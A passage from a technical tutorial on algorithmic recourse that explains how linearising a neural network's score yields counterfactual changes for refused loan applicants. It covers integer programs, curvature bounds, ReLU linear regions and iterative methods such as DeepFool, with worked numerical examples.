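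The absolute values in the cost are not linear, but a standard device removes them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), which also minimises an L1 cost, splits each change into a rise pᵢ and a fall qᵢ, neither of them negative, so that δᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ. If a unit of change in feature i costs cᵢ, the program is

minimise Σ cᵢ(pᵢ + qᵢ) subject to w·(p − q) ≥ m, A(p − q) + b ≥ 0, and p, q ≥ 0.

The solution never gives a feature both a nonzero increase and a nonzero decrease, since subtracting the smaller from both would leave δ the same and lower the objective. For the L∞ norm, one minimises a number t and requires every δᵢ to lie between −t and t. The L2 norm gives a quadratic program, which is still convex.

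If the applicant can raise her income by at most 1, that closes half the gap, and she needs 2 more units of time in the job to close the rest. The solution is (1, 2) in all three norms, so the L1 solution now changes two features instead of one. In general, some optimal L1 solution changes no more features than there are binding inequalities, including the one for the score, so the advice tends to involve more features as limits are added.

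Ross and colleagues search for the change that most improves the predicted score, which is a different linear program over the same polytope. They leave cost out of the objective because they mainly need a fast way to generate changes during training, so only the size of the polytope limits cost. Their standard choice lets each feature move by at most δ_max, which makes the polytope a box and the solution one of its corners. With δ_max = 2, the solution in the example is (2, 2), which gives a predicted score of 1, so the applicant does more than the linearisation requires. In their experiments they set δ_max to 0.75 standard deviations. The best change is then (0.75, 0.75), which leaves the predicted score at −0.875, so the linearisation predicts that no permitted change will succeed.

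An answer that overshoots can be shrunk until its predicted score is exactly 0. Here (2, 2) becomes (1.33, 1.33), the L∞ answer. The shrunken change is still permitted if the polytope includes making no change, as Ross and colleagues assume. With other limits or another norm, however, it may not be the smallest change that reaches a score of 0.

### Discrete changes

Linear programs can return fractional changes, such as closing 1.6 credit cards or acquiring 0.8 of a degree. Rounding these values is a poor remedy. If both features in the example must change by whole numbers, rounding the L2 answer to the nearest integers gives (2, 1), but (2, 0) is a smaller change and already reaches the required predicted score of 0. Rounding down gives (1, 0), which has a predicted score of only −1.

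Ustun and colleagues use an integer program instead. For each actionable feature j, they list the permitted changes aⱼ₁, aⱼ₂, … and calculate the cost cⱼₖ of each in advance. A variable vⱼₖ equals 1 if the plan includes that change and 0 if it doesn't. The program is

minimise Σ cⱼₖvⱼₖ subject to Σ wⱼaⱼₖvⱼₖ ≥ m, with at most one change per feature.

The costs are a list of numbers, so they can follow any curve. With squared distance, changes of 1, 2 and 3 cost 1, 4 and 9. The program then chooses (2, 0), which costs 4, over (1, 2) and (2, 1), which cost 5 each. Extra constraints can require, for example, that the applicant ends up in exactly one housing category.

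This is a form of the knapsack problem, so it is NP-hard in general, but modern solvers are fast on problems of the size that arises here. In experiments on credit models with up to 26 features, Ustun and colleagues found a provably optimal answer, or proved that no answer existed, in under 0.1 seconds.

Continuous features also have to go on a grid, which increases the distance from the original input by a limited amount. Starting from the best continuous change, we can move each feature to the next grid point in the direction that raises the score. The result still meets the target, and this step moves no feature further than the largest gap in its grid, so the L2 distance grows by at most the square root of the sum of these squared gaps. For whole-number steps in two features, this bound is 1.41, while the actual increase in the example is 0.21, from 1.79 to 2.

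Ustun and colleagues propose measuring changes to features in population percentiles, so that the features' units don't matter. One of their costs is the largest percentile shift in any feature, a percentile version of the L∞ norm. Another gives the same percentile rise a higher cost when a person already ranks high. It sums the logarithm of (1 − q)/(1 − q′) over the features, where q and q′ are the percentiles before and after the rise, written as fractions. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would give every rise a negative cost.) Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has a cost of 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of 0.69.

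The solver can also produce a list of alternatives, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. After each solution, they add a constraint that rules out the same combination of features and solve again. For one person denied by a credit model, the list included raising the latest payment from $0 to $790, or raising it to $515 and having one more month with a zero balance. A list is particularly useful with a linearised network because, if the first change doesn't change the network's decision, the person can try another.

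#### Using the integer program on a network

Ross and colleagues pass their linearised score to this solver. A solver for linear models takes a rule of the form w·x′ ≥ t, where x′ is the applicant's changed features. The linearised network fits that form only if t = w·x + m, where x is the applicant's current features. Their formula gives the threshold as m alone, which is right only if the solver measures every feature from its current value. The applicant on £30,000 has a score of −1.2, which rises by 0.08 per £1,000. With m = 1.2 as the threshold, she seems to qualify already, since 0.08 × 30 is 2.4, and the solver would recommend no change. The correct threshold is 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6, which she reaches at £45,000.

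If a model is truly linear and the solver reports that no solution exists, this proves that the person has no recourse. The proof still holds when the solver searches a grid, provided the grid includes both ends of each feature's permitted range. Ustun and colleagues point out that it no longer holds when the linear model is only a local approximation. For example, the two-unit network from earlier has the linearisation x − 1 at 0.1. If x must stay between −1 and 0.5, the solver finds no solution, even though the network approves x = −1/3.

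### Letting other features respond

The steps so far assume that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the applicant raises her income by changing employer, and her years in the job fall by 0.5 for each unit of extra income. The L1 advice of (2, 0) then takes her to (2, −1), where the linearised score is −0.5, so she misses the target.

*Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) uses a generative model to learn such dependencies from data. Its method, DEAR, trains an encoder to produce a hidden code v that summarises everything about a person except a chosen feature. A decoder then reconstructs all the features from v and the chosen feature. When the chosen feature is changed and v is held fixed, the decoder's output shows how the other features respond.

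The linear step needs the decoder's Jacobian Y, which lists how fast each feature moves when the chosen one rises. If the chosen feature changes by d, the whole input changes by about Y·d and the score by about (∇f(x)·Y)·d. The quantity e = ∇f(x)·Y is therefore the effective slope, which includes the knock-on effects. Replacing the ordinary slope with e in the penalised formula gives

d = m·e/(λ + e²) and δ = Y·d.

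As λ goes to 0, d becomes m/e. For the applicant who changes employer, Y is (1, −0.5) and e is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so she has to raise her income by 2.67, and her years in the job fall by 1.33. If she gets a promotion instead, and her years in the job rise by 0.5 for each unit of income, e is 1.25. The required rise in income is then 1.6 and the full change is (1.6, 0.8). This equals the L2 answer because Y points in the same direction as the gradient. DEAR therefore favours features for which Y and the gradient are well aligned.

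With several chosen features, Y is a matrix, e becomes the vector Yᵀ∇f(x), and e² in the denominator becomes its squared length. The paper presents this as the solution when the cost is the full change in the input, but its proof uses a cost that counts only the direct change d. The two costs can lead to different plans even as λ goes to 0. With one chosen feature, as the authors recommend, the difference disappears in that limit because only one value of d closes the gap.

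The formula also assumes that v stays the same when the chosen feature changes. If v still contained information about income, the decoder's response to income alone would miss part of the effect. DEAR therefore adds a training penalty on how much the decoder's response to the chosen feature depends on v. Even when this works, the step linearises both the decoder and the network, and either approximation can introduce error.

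Pawelczyk and colleagues use the formula to understand which features to choose. To find the counterfactual, they run gradient descent through the full decoder and network until the decision changes. DEAR's reported success rate of 100% on three datasets therefore applies to that search, not to a single linear step.

The decoder learns which features occur together, not which features cause others, and the DEAR paper warns against reading its output as causal. In one example, a network predicts that a person who works no hours earns less than $50,000. A gradient search that treats features as independent recommends, among other things, ageing from 45 to 58 and having less education. DEAR changes neither and reduces the person's capital loss from 60 to 41. The decoder then raises the weekly hours from 0 to 24 and gives the person a specialised occupation, though losing less money on investments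 would cause neither change.

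## How the approximation error changes the counterfactual

We can solve the example network from the last section, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.8·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2, by hand and compare the linear answers with the true ones. The linearisation at (0, 0) omits the max term, but once x₁ passes 1, the hidden unit switches on and the slope for income falls from 1 to 0.2.

The L2 advice was (1.6, 0.8). The true score there is 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.48 − 2 = −0.48, so the bank refuses her again. The L1 and L∞ advice fails as well.

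| Norm | Linear answer | True score there | True optimum | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1.6, 0.8) | −0.48 | (1, 2) | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| L1 | (2, 0) | −0.80 | (1, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| L∞ | (1.33, 1.33) | −0.27 | (1.71, 1.71) | 1.33 | 1.71 |

The real boundary consists of two straight pieces, x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 2 for x₁ ≤ 1 and 0.2x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1.2 for x₁ ≥ 1. If both pieces are extended into full lines, the point closest to the applicant is (1.6, 0.8) on the first line and (0.83, 2.07) on the second. Each point lies outside its own piece, so the nearest real boundary point is the corner (1, 2), where the pieces meet. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes two ways in which the nearest boundary point of a ReLU network can change abruptly. It can move onto a fold where flat pieces meet, as it does here, or switch from one piece to another.

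The linear L2 counterfactual changes the applicant's income twice as much as her time in the job, whereas the true optimum changes her time in the job twice as much as her income.

Flipping the sign of the max term makes extra income count for more above x₁ = 1. The gradient at (0, 0) doesn't change, so the linear advice is still to move to (1.6, 0.8). The true score there is now +0.48, and the bank approves. But the nearest counterfactual is (1.44, 0.40), at a distance of 1.50, so the advised change is valid but 19% larger than necessary.

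Approximation error can therefore harm the applicant by making the counterfactual invalid, making it larger than necessary, or changing the wrong features. Correcting one of these problems can leave the others in place. If she continues in the direction of the failed L2 advice, the bank approves her at (2.67, 1.33), a distance of 2.98. That is a third more than the optimum, and most of the change is still in income. In the flipped network, stopping as soon as the same path reaches the boundary gives a distance of 1.53, so nearly all of the excess came from going past the boundary.

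### Bounds for a smooth network

Networks with smooth activation functions, such as sigmoid, tanh or softplus (a rounded ReLU), have second derivatives everywhere, and a bound on them also bounds the error. Let m = −f(x) be the gap in score to the boundary and G the L2 norm of the gradient at x. The linear estimate of the distance is then m/G. Suppose the curvature is at most M, meaning that the slope of the score along any straight line changes by at most M per unit of distance.

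Consider moving a distance r from x in any direction. The slope is at most G at the start and at most G + Mt after a distance t. Adding up these slopes from 0 to r gives a total gain of at most Gr + Mr²/2, in which Mr²/2 is the largest possible Taylor remainder. A counterfactual needs a gain of at least m, so its distance must satisfy

r ≥ (−G + √(G² + 2Mm))/M.

For an upper bound, move in the direction of the gradient. The slope starts at G and is still at least G − Mt after a distance t, so the gain is at least Gr − Mr²/2. This reaches m at

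r = (G − √(G² − 2Mm))/M,

provided that G² ≥ 2Mm. If G² is smaller, the guaranteed gain peaks at G²/(2M), which is less than m, and the network may have no counterfactual at all.

With m = 2, G = 2 and M = 0.5, the linear estimate is 1 and the true distance lies between 0.90 and 1.17. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) prove both formulas for attacks on classifiers. They also cover other norms, where G is the dual norm of the gradient. Their M only has to bound how much the gradient at other points differs from the gradient at x, so it can be smaller than a bound that must hold between every pair of points.

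No method can narrow this range using only the score and gradient at x. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) shows this with two functions whose scores along the gradient direction are −m + Gt + Mt²/2 and −m + Gt − Mt²/2. Both have the same score and gradient at x, but here the first reaches the boundary at 0.90 and the second at 1.17. A method that uses only the score and gradient must recommend the same distance for both, so it either stops short of the boundary on the second or goes at least 0.27 too far on the first.

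#### A similar theorem about attacks

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) bounds the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an input. The derivation uses the training loss, but the algebra is the same for a score. The lower bound is the one above, with M replaced by ν, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives at x, which is the greatest upward curvature in any direction.

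Their upper bound is different because it follows the direction u of that fastest bend instead of the gradient:

(|∇f(x)·u|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νm/(∇f(x)·u)²) − 1).

The bound shrinks as ν grows because upward bending helps on this path. The upper bound derived earlier grows with M because the path there might bend downwards. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues can rule out downward bending because they assume that the function is exactly quadratic near x and that ν is not negative.

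If the gradient points along u, their two bounds coincide, and with the numbers above and ν = 0.5 both equal 0.90. This is the correct distance for a quadratic that bends upwards. For a network that bends upwards at x and downwards further on, the true distance could be longer. Their theorem is suited to explaining why low curvature makes a network harder to attack, but it doesn't guarantee that a step of a given length will succeed for an applicant.

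The two bounds are closer when the gradient lines up better with u. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.43 for a network that classifies small photographs, and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. In the numerical example, these alignments would give upper bounds of 1.59 and 0.98.

### Why the direction of the bend matters

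The bounds are the same for upward and downward curvature, but the sign of the curvature determines whether the bank approves an applicant who takes the suggested step. Let κ be the curvature at x along the gradient direction, positive if the slope increases in that direction, and let d = m/G be the length of the linear step. The linear prediction at the end of the step is exactly 0, so the true score there equals the linearisation error, which is about κd²/2. If κ is positive, the step crosses the boundary and is longer than necessary, while if κ is negative, it stops short and the counterfactual is invalid. For example, with m = G = 2, so that d = 1, and a constant κ of −0.5, the true score is −0.25 and the applicant has to move 1.17 instead of 1 to reach the boundary.

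Yueksel shows that if the curvature along the path changes by at most L per unit of distance, the sign of κ determines the outcome whenever |κ| is greater than Ld/3. When |κ| is smaller, the curvature can change enough during the step to reverse the result.

The rule was usually correct on small networks. Yueksel trained 80 networks, each with two softplus hidden layers, on recidivism, credit, income and clothing-image data. The sign of κ correctly predicted whether the step would succeed for 94.7% of about 24,000 test inputs outside the desired class. Accuracy was 82.5% for the image networks without curvature regularisation. The evidence for deep networks is much weaker. On an 18-layer network for face images, the share of inputs with κ ≥ 0 differed from the share of successful steps by 35 percentage points.

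Even a small error in the distance can keep a linear step from reaching the boundary. On the Adult income data, the step differed from the distance needed along the path by only 0.10 on average, but nearly all the steps were too short, so fewer than 1% reached the boundary.

Curvature also depends on how the score is scaled. This explains the earlier finding that linearising a probability overshoots while linearising its logarithm undershoots. For a refused applicant, the sigmoid bends upwards as a function of the logit and its logarithm bends downwards, although the network and its boundary are the same in both cases. Yueksel shows that rescaling the score with an increasing function can produce any positive step length and can give κ either sign. On three datasets, a few such rescalings moved the share of successful steps from 0 to 1 without changing any decision. A measured curvature therefore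 describes only the score that the method linearises.

### Aiming for a higher score

If we know M, we can make the step long enough to succeed in the worst case. In the numerical example, this means moving 1.17 in the gradient direction, where the linearisation predicts a score of 2 × 1.17 − 2 = 0.34. Setting the target at 0.34 instead of 0 therefore guarantees approval by the real network. This step is 17% longer than the linear estimate and, since no counterfactual is closer than 0.90, at most 30% longer than the shortest step that would work.

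The same reasoning works when the change can't follow the gradient exactly. A change δ is sure to succeed if its predicted gain, minus the worst possible remainder, still closes the gap:

∇f(x)·δ − (M/2)‖δ‖₂² ≥ m.

Completing the square shows that the changes satisfying this condition form a ball centred at ∇f(x)/M with radius √(G² − 2Mm)/M. Here the centre is 4 units from x and the radius is 2.83, so the nearest point is 1.17 away, as before. The ball replaces the half-space in the linearised problem. It is also convex, so standard software can still solve the problem with added limits on the applicant's changes. If G² is less than 2Mm, no change satisfies the condition.

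Unlike the half-space, the ball is bounded, so a counterfactual can overshoot it. Along the gradient, the guarantee ends at 6.83, where the linearisation predicts a score of 11.7. A higher target would move the applicant past that point, where the curvature could again leave her short of approval.

A margin is useful even when the linearisation is exact. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that, under mild conditions, an arbitrarily small change in the applicant's features can make the least-effort recourse fail. The least-effort counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so even a small error can put it on the wrong side.

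M is hard to find. For a network with one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives is a sum over the hidden units. In each term, only the second derivative of the unit's activation function varies with the input, and its maximum is known. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use this to obtain a bound that holds over the whole input space. For deeper networks they multiply the norms of the weight matrices, and the resulting bound is very loose.

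Their experiments on handwritten digits show how quickly this happens. They used the curvature bound to compute a guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary, and compared it with the distance guaranteed by CROWN, an established method that encloses the network between linear functions. On ordinarily trained two-layer networks, the curvature method gave the stronger guarantee, with an average of 0.49 against CROWN's 0.28. With four layers, it gave only 0.0045, against CROWN's 0.195. An M that loose would usually leave the ball of guaranteed changes empty, unless the bank had trained its network to have low curvature.

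#### Margins estimated from the network's behaviour

A cheaper approach is to run the network once at the end of the linear step. Yueksel treats the score found there as if constant curvature had caused it, which gives an estimate of κ̂ = 2f(x + δ)/d², and then uses the step length

2d/(1 + √(1 + 2κ̂d/G)).

If the applicant in the numerical example scores −0.25 after the step of 1, κ̂ is −0.5 and the corrected length is 1.17. This estimate can still fall slightly short, so Yueksel adds a margin. The method calculates how far the corrected step misses the boundary for each person in a held-out group of other refused people, then lengthens every new step by an amount that would have been enough for 95% of them. If new applicants resemble the held-out group, no more than about 5% will receive a step that stops short.

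Across the 80 networks, this method reached the boundary for 96.0% of people and overshot it by an average of 0.0016. Multiplying everyone's step by the same factor, tuned on validation data, reached the boundary for 98.2% but overshot by an average of 0.061. Part of the extra overshoot comes from the higher success rate. The rest arises because a common factor also lengthens steps that were already too long, while this method adapts the correction to each person.

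None of these margins corrects the direction of the change. In the two-feature ReLU example, the L2 advice works once the target reaches 1.33, at the distance of 2.98 found earlier. The L1 advice needs a target of 4, which sends the applicant to (6, 0), twice as far in L1 distance as the true optimum. The L∞ advice needs a target of only 0.57 and reaches the true optimum, because the linear and true answers both change the two features equally.

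### ReLU networks and the size of the linear region

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, all second derivatives are zero, and at the region's edges they don't exist. Measuring the curvature at x would therefore suggest M = 0, and both bounds would shrink to the linear estimate. In the two-feature example, this would put the nearest counterfactual at exactly 1.79, but it is at 2.24.

Replacing max(0, z) with a smooth function shows where the curvature is. The function ln(1 + e^(βz))/β approaches max(0, z) as β grows, while the peak in its second derivative gets higher and narrower. The peak height is β/4, so the curvature of the example network can reach 0.8 × β/4 = 0.2β. At β = 10, M is 2 and 2Mm is about 8, which is above G², 1.25, so the guarantee no longer holds. Because the curvature at a single point is uninformative, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measure how much the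 gradient changes over a short finite step.

Gaines and Bi (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that all the nonlinearity of a ReLU network occurs where linear regions meet. Each time the path crosses an edge, its slope changes for the rest of the path, so the total error is exactly the sum, over all crossings, of the change in slope times the remaining distance. In the example, the L2 step has length 1.79 and crosses the edge after 1.12, leaving 0.67. The slope along the path drops by 0.716 at the edge, so the shortfall is 0.716 × 0.67 = 0.48.

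The first thing to find out is therefore whether the step leaves the region at all. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show how to compute the region's radius around x, the largest distance one can move in every direction without reaching an edge. Let zⱼ be the weighted sum that enters hidden unit j. The unit switches when zⱼ crosses 0. Within the region zⱼ is a linear function of the input, even for units in later layers, so the distance to its switching point is |zⱼ|/‖∇zⱼ‖₂. The radius is the smallest of these distances:

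radius = min over j of |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖₂.

The distances for later layers are correct only as long as no unit in an earlier layer has switched. The smallest distance is still correct, because no unit switches before the path reaches the nearest edge. If changes are measured in another norm, the divisor is the dual norm of ∇zⱼ.

The example has one hidden unit, with z = x₁ − 1. At (0, 0), z is −1 and its gradient is (1, 0), so the radius is 1. The L2 step is 1.79, which is longer than the radius, so the linearisation can't be trusted. With a step shorter than the radius, the linear answer would have been valid and optimal, because the network is exactly linear within that distance of the applicant.

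The radius allows for the worst direction, but the applicant moves in only one, so a step longer than the radius can still stay in the same linear region as x. Linear regions are convex, so the whole step stays in the region if its endpoint, x + δ, does. One can check this by running the network at x + δ and comparing which units are on there and at x. With income fixed, the linear advice was the step (0, 4). Its length is four times the radius, but the hidden unit stays off throughout and the true score at the endpoint is exactly 0.

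A counterfactual that passes this check is valid, but another region may contain a closer one. In the two-unit network from the first section, the linear step from 0.1 to 1 stays in one region, but the nearest counterfactual, at −1/3, is on the other side of an edge. The radius at 0.1 is only 0.1, which is shorter than the step, so it does not rule out a closer counterfactual in another region.

#### How large the regions are in practice

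Lee and colleagues measured the radius for 10,000 test images of handwritten digits on an ordinary four-layer ReLU network. The median was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091, and no two images shared a region. Singla and Feizi's average minimum distance on the same dataset was 0.49. They used a different network, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a counterfactual is typically hundreds of radii away. On networks like this, the step to the counterfactual will nearly always be longer than the radius.

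The advice can still work when the comparison fails. Crossing a region's edge switches one unit, which may change the slope very little, and the changes from many crossings can partly cancel. Small regions prevent a proof that the approximation is exact, but they don't determine how large the error is.

Gaines and Bi prove that a network's regions have on average at most twice as many neighbours as there are features, however wide or deep the network is. In their experiments, regions containing data had more neighbours on average than other regions. Applicants are therefore somewhat more likely than random inputs to be in a region with many edges to cross.

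The regions near the data may grow during training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) discusses experiments in which the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply late in training. Larger regions extend the range over which the linear approximation holds, but networks that go through this drop also tend to become nearly constant within each region. If the score is almost flat around an applicant, G is close to 0 and the linear estimate m/G becomes very large.

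### Where large errors are likely

#### Applicants far from the boundary

For a given gradient, the error in the distance grows at least as fast as the square of the distance. The bounds for G = 2 and M = 0.5 show how quickly the linear estimate becomes unreliable as the gap widens.

| Gap m | Linear estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
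| 4 | 2 | 1.66 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | none |

Whenever the upper bound exists, the linear estimate is at most about 21% too long, but the true distance can be up to twice the estimate. The people the model rejects by the widest margin are therefore at the greatest risk of being advised to make a change too small to reverse the decision.

The approximation error can affect groups differently. In Yueksel's experiments on the COMPAS recidivism data, d²/G, which sets the scale of the error, had a median of 0.75 for African-American defendants and 0.20 for white defendants. Paths for African-American defendants also bent downwards more often, and their linear steps reached the boundary 67% of the time, compared with 89% for white defendants. Yueksel doesn't attribute the gap to curvature alone, and two other datasets showed no gap of 10 points or more.

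#### Saturated units

A sigmoid or tanh unit is saturated when its input is so large, in either direction, that its output barely responds. For example, if the score is f(x) = tanh(x), an applicant at x = −2 scores 0.96 below the boundary's score of 0, and the slope there is 0.07. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is therefore 13.6, while the actual distance is 2. In Entesari and colleagues' plot of the same function, the steepest average slope between this point and any other is about 0.58, eight times the slope at the point itself.

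Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of security, because attacks may still fool the network easily. An applicant would make the equivalent mistake by concluding that approval is out of reach when a modest change would be enough.

A unit can also saturate during the step. If f(x) = tanh(x) − 0.9, the linear approximation estimates that an applicant at x = 0 must move 0.9 to reach the decision boundary, but the actual distance is 1.47. If f(x) = tanh(x) − 1.1, the estimate is 1.1, but no counterfactual exists because tanh never exceeds 1.

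A ReLU unit that is off has a slope of exactly zero, so any feature that acts only through that unit looks irrelevant. Suppose

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5x₁ + 2·max(0, x₂ − 0.5) − 2,

and the applicant is at (0, 0). The gradient is (0.5, 0), so the linear advice is (4, 0), and it works. But the true L2 optimum is (0.35, 1.41), which costs 1.46 and relies mainly on the feature that the linearisation ignored. The advice is 2.7 times as costly as necessary and changes the wrong feature, although it passes the validity test, and the step never leaves its linear region.

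#### Categorical features

For continuous features, a smaller gap means a shorter step and a smaller error. An applicant can't partly change category, so for categorical features a smaller gap doesn't shorten the step or reduce the error. If separate 0/1 features represent the categories, moving from one category to another changes two of them by 1, a distance of √2. With M = 0.5, the remainder can then be as large as 0.5, even for an applicant whose gap is only 0.1. Standardising the features makes the step to a rare category longer. If 5% of applicants belong to a category, its 0/1 feature has a standard deviation of 0.22, so switching it on is a change of 4.6 standard deviations.

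The slope at a binary feature's current value can also differ from the effect of switching the feature. Let h be 0 for an applicant who rents and 1 for one who owns a home, and suppose the score includes 0.2h + 1.6·max(0, h − 0.5). At h = 0 the slope is 0.2, so the linearisation predicts a gain of 0.2 from buying a home, but the real gain is 1. No applicant has a value of h between 0 and 1, so the training data don't determine how the score changes between them. Another network could make the same decision about every real applicant but have a slope of 2 at h = 0.

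The real gain from a switch is the difference between the network's scores before and after it, which takes only one extra run of the network to compute.

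## Repeating the linearisation and searching the linear pieces exactly

If a linear step falls short, the simplest repair is to take another one. The procedure runs the real network at x + δ. If the bank would still refuse the applicant there, it computes the gradient at that point, solves the linearised problem again and adds the new step to the old one. Each round needs only one more gradient.

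### DeepFool's loop

DeepFool, the attack that repeats the L2 step until the decision changes, is the standard version of this loop. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give these steps for a network with two classes:

1. Start at x₀ = x.
2. Compute the score f(xᵢ) and the gradient ∇f(xᵢ).
3. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².
4. If the network's decision hasn't changed, go back to step 2.
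5. Multiply the total change by 1.02.

In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.8·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2, the first step led to (1.6, 0.8), where the true score is −0.48. The hidden unit is active at this point, so the gradient is now (0.2, 0.5) and its squared length is 0.29. The second step is (0.48/0.29)·(0.2, 0.5) = (0.33, 0.83) and takes the applicant to (1.93, 1.63). This step stays inside one linear region, so the true score is exactly 0 and the bank approves. The applicant ends up 2.53 from the starting point, 13% farther than the true optimum at 2.24.

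The loop works for other norms too if each step uses the matching closed form.

| Norm | After one step | After two steps | True optimum | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1.6, 0.8) | (1.93, 1.63) | (1, 2) | 13% |
| L1 | (2, 0) | (2, 1.6) | (1, 2) | 20% |
| L∞ | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.71, 1.71) | (1.71, 1.71) | 0% |

The final multiplication by 1.02 matters when the score bends downwards, because each step then stops short of the boundary. For f(x) = tanh(x) − 0.9 and an applicant at 0, the boundary is at 1.472. The loop moves the applicant to 0.90, 1.28, 1.44 and 1.471, getting closer to the boundary without ever crossing it. Multiplying the last point by 1.02 gives 1.50, which is approved.

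Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the loop typically needed fewer than three steps on image classifiers. For one network that classifies small photographs, the loop took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with more than 50 seconds for an older penalised search, and it found slightly smaller changes.

With several classes, DeepFool moves the input towards whichever other class is nearest under the linear approximation. This suits an attacker, but an applicant seeking approval could end up with "refer to a manager". A recourse method should linearise only the inequalities that define "approve" and repeat the step until all of them hold on the real network.

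### Why the result is valid but not minimal

The loop stops only when the real network changes its decision, so any result it returns is valid, but it may return nothing. For example, f(x) = tanh(x) − 1.1 has no counterfactual, and the steps from x = 0 are 1.1, 0.8, 1.8 and then 41 as the slope approaches zero. Any implementation therefore needs a cap on the number of steps.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives a convergence theorem. It assumes that the gradient is never shorter than ζ near x, that it changes by at most β per unit of distance, and that the boundary is closer than (ζ/β)². The last condition can't be quite right, because ζ/β is itself a distance. The condition therefore compares a distance with a squared distance, and whether it holds depends on the units. For example, tanh(x) with an applicant at −2 satisfies it in small enough units,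 but the first step overshoots the boundary at 0 and lands at 11.6. The general idea is still sound, since the loop converges if the boundary is close and the gradient is large and steady.

Minimality fails for a different reason. Each step is the shortest way to the linearised boundary from the current point, but what matters to the applicant is the total change from where she started. In the example, the first step changed income by 1.6 because income had a large effect on the output in the first linearisation. By the second step income has almost no effect, but the loop never reverses any of the earlier change.

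Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured two signs of this on photographs. For 1,000 images, they could shrink DeepFool's changes to roughly 90% of their length before the changes stopped fooling the network, so about a tenth of a typical change's length was unnecessary. The changes also met the boundary at a slant, whereas the shortest route to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, with the total change δ parallel to the gradient at x + δ.

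Their method, SuperDeepFool, adds a step that enforces this. Once DeepFool has reached the boundary, SuperDeepFool replaces δ with its projection onto the current gradient, then runs DeepFool again from the new point. This lowered the median change from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradients computed from 14 to 32. DeepFool's median was therefore at least 50% above what was achievable, well above the 13% in the example.

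In the example, projecting (1.93, 1.63) onto the vector (0.2, 0.5) gives (0.83, 2.07). The bank refuses there, but one more DeepFool step reaches (0.94, 2.12), which it approves at a distance of 2.32, 4% above the optimum. The next projection returns to (1.6, 0.8), so the method cycles. The true optimum is at a corner of the boundary, where no single direction is perpendicular to it. With a ReLU network, it is therefore safer to save the closest valid point found so far than to wait for the method to converge.

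Another option is to solve each linearised problem from the original input. If one uses only the newest inequality, the example alternates forever between (1.6, 0.8) and (0.83, 2.07), and the bank refuses both. Keeping the old inequalities fixes this. The first two are

δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ ≥ 2 and 0.2δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ ≥ 1.2,

and the smallest change that satisfies both is (1, 2), the true optimum. This works because the example's score only ever bends downwards, so a linearisation never underestimates it and no inequality rules out a valid counterfactual. In the flipped network, where extra income counts for more above x₁ = 1, the first inequality already excludes the best answer, (1.44, 0.40).

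### Limiting, checking and trimming the steps

A step limit keeps the loop from using a linearisation too far from the point where it was taken. For a ReLU network, the natural limit is the edge of the linear region. In the example, the applicant would stop at (1, 0.5), where the hidden unit switches on and the score is −0.75. From there the new gradient leads to (1.52, 1.79), which is 2.35 from the starting point. This reduces the excess over the optimum from 13% to 5%. Shorter steps would not reduce it further, since this path already follows the gradient exactly. The remaining 5% arises because the loop never undoes earlier moves.

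Backtracking means comparing the predicted gain in score with the real gain and shortening the step if the real gain is too small. It protects against steps that jump over an approved area and land somewhere worse, but it does less to reduce cost. In the example, the first step has a predicted gain of 2 and a real gain of 1.52. A common rule shortens a step only if it achieves less than a quarter of the predicted gain, so it would accept this step.

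A final line search shortens steps that went too far. The network refuses x and approves the endpoint, so one can test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends get different decisions, and repeat. Twenty runs of the network locate a crossing to within a millionth of the original length. For the tanh(x) applicant at −2, this cuts the change from 13.6 to the optimal 2. The search can't correct a wrong direction, and it may miss the nearest crossing if the line crosses the boundary several times. It can't shorten the step to (1.93, 1.63), because no earlier point on that line is approved.

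### Gradient descent as many short linear steps

Wachter's penalised search looks like a different kind of method, but it uses the same linearisation. With target s, the objective is λ(f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′). One step of gradient descent with step size η changes x′ by

2ηλ(s − f(x′))∇f(x′) − η∇d(x, x′).

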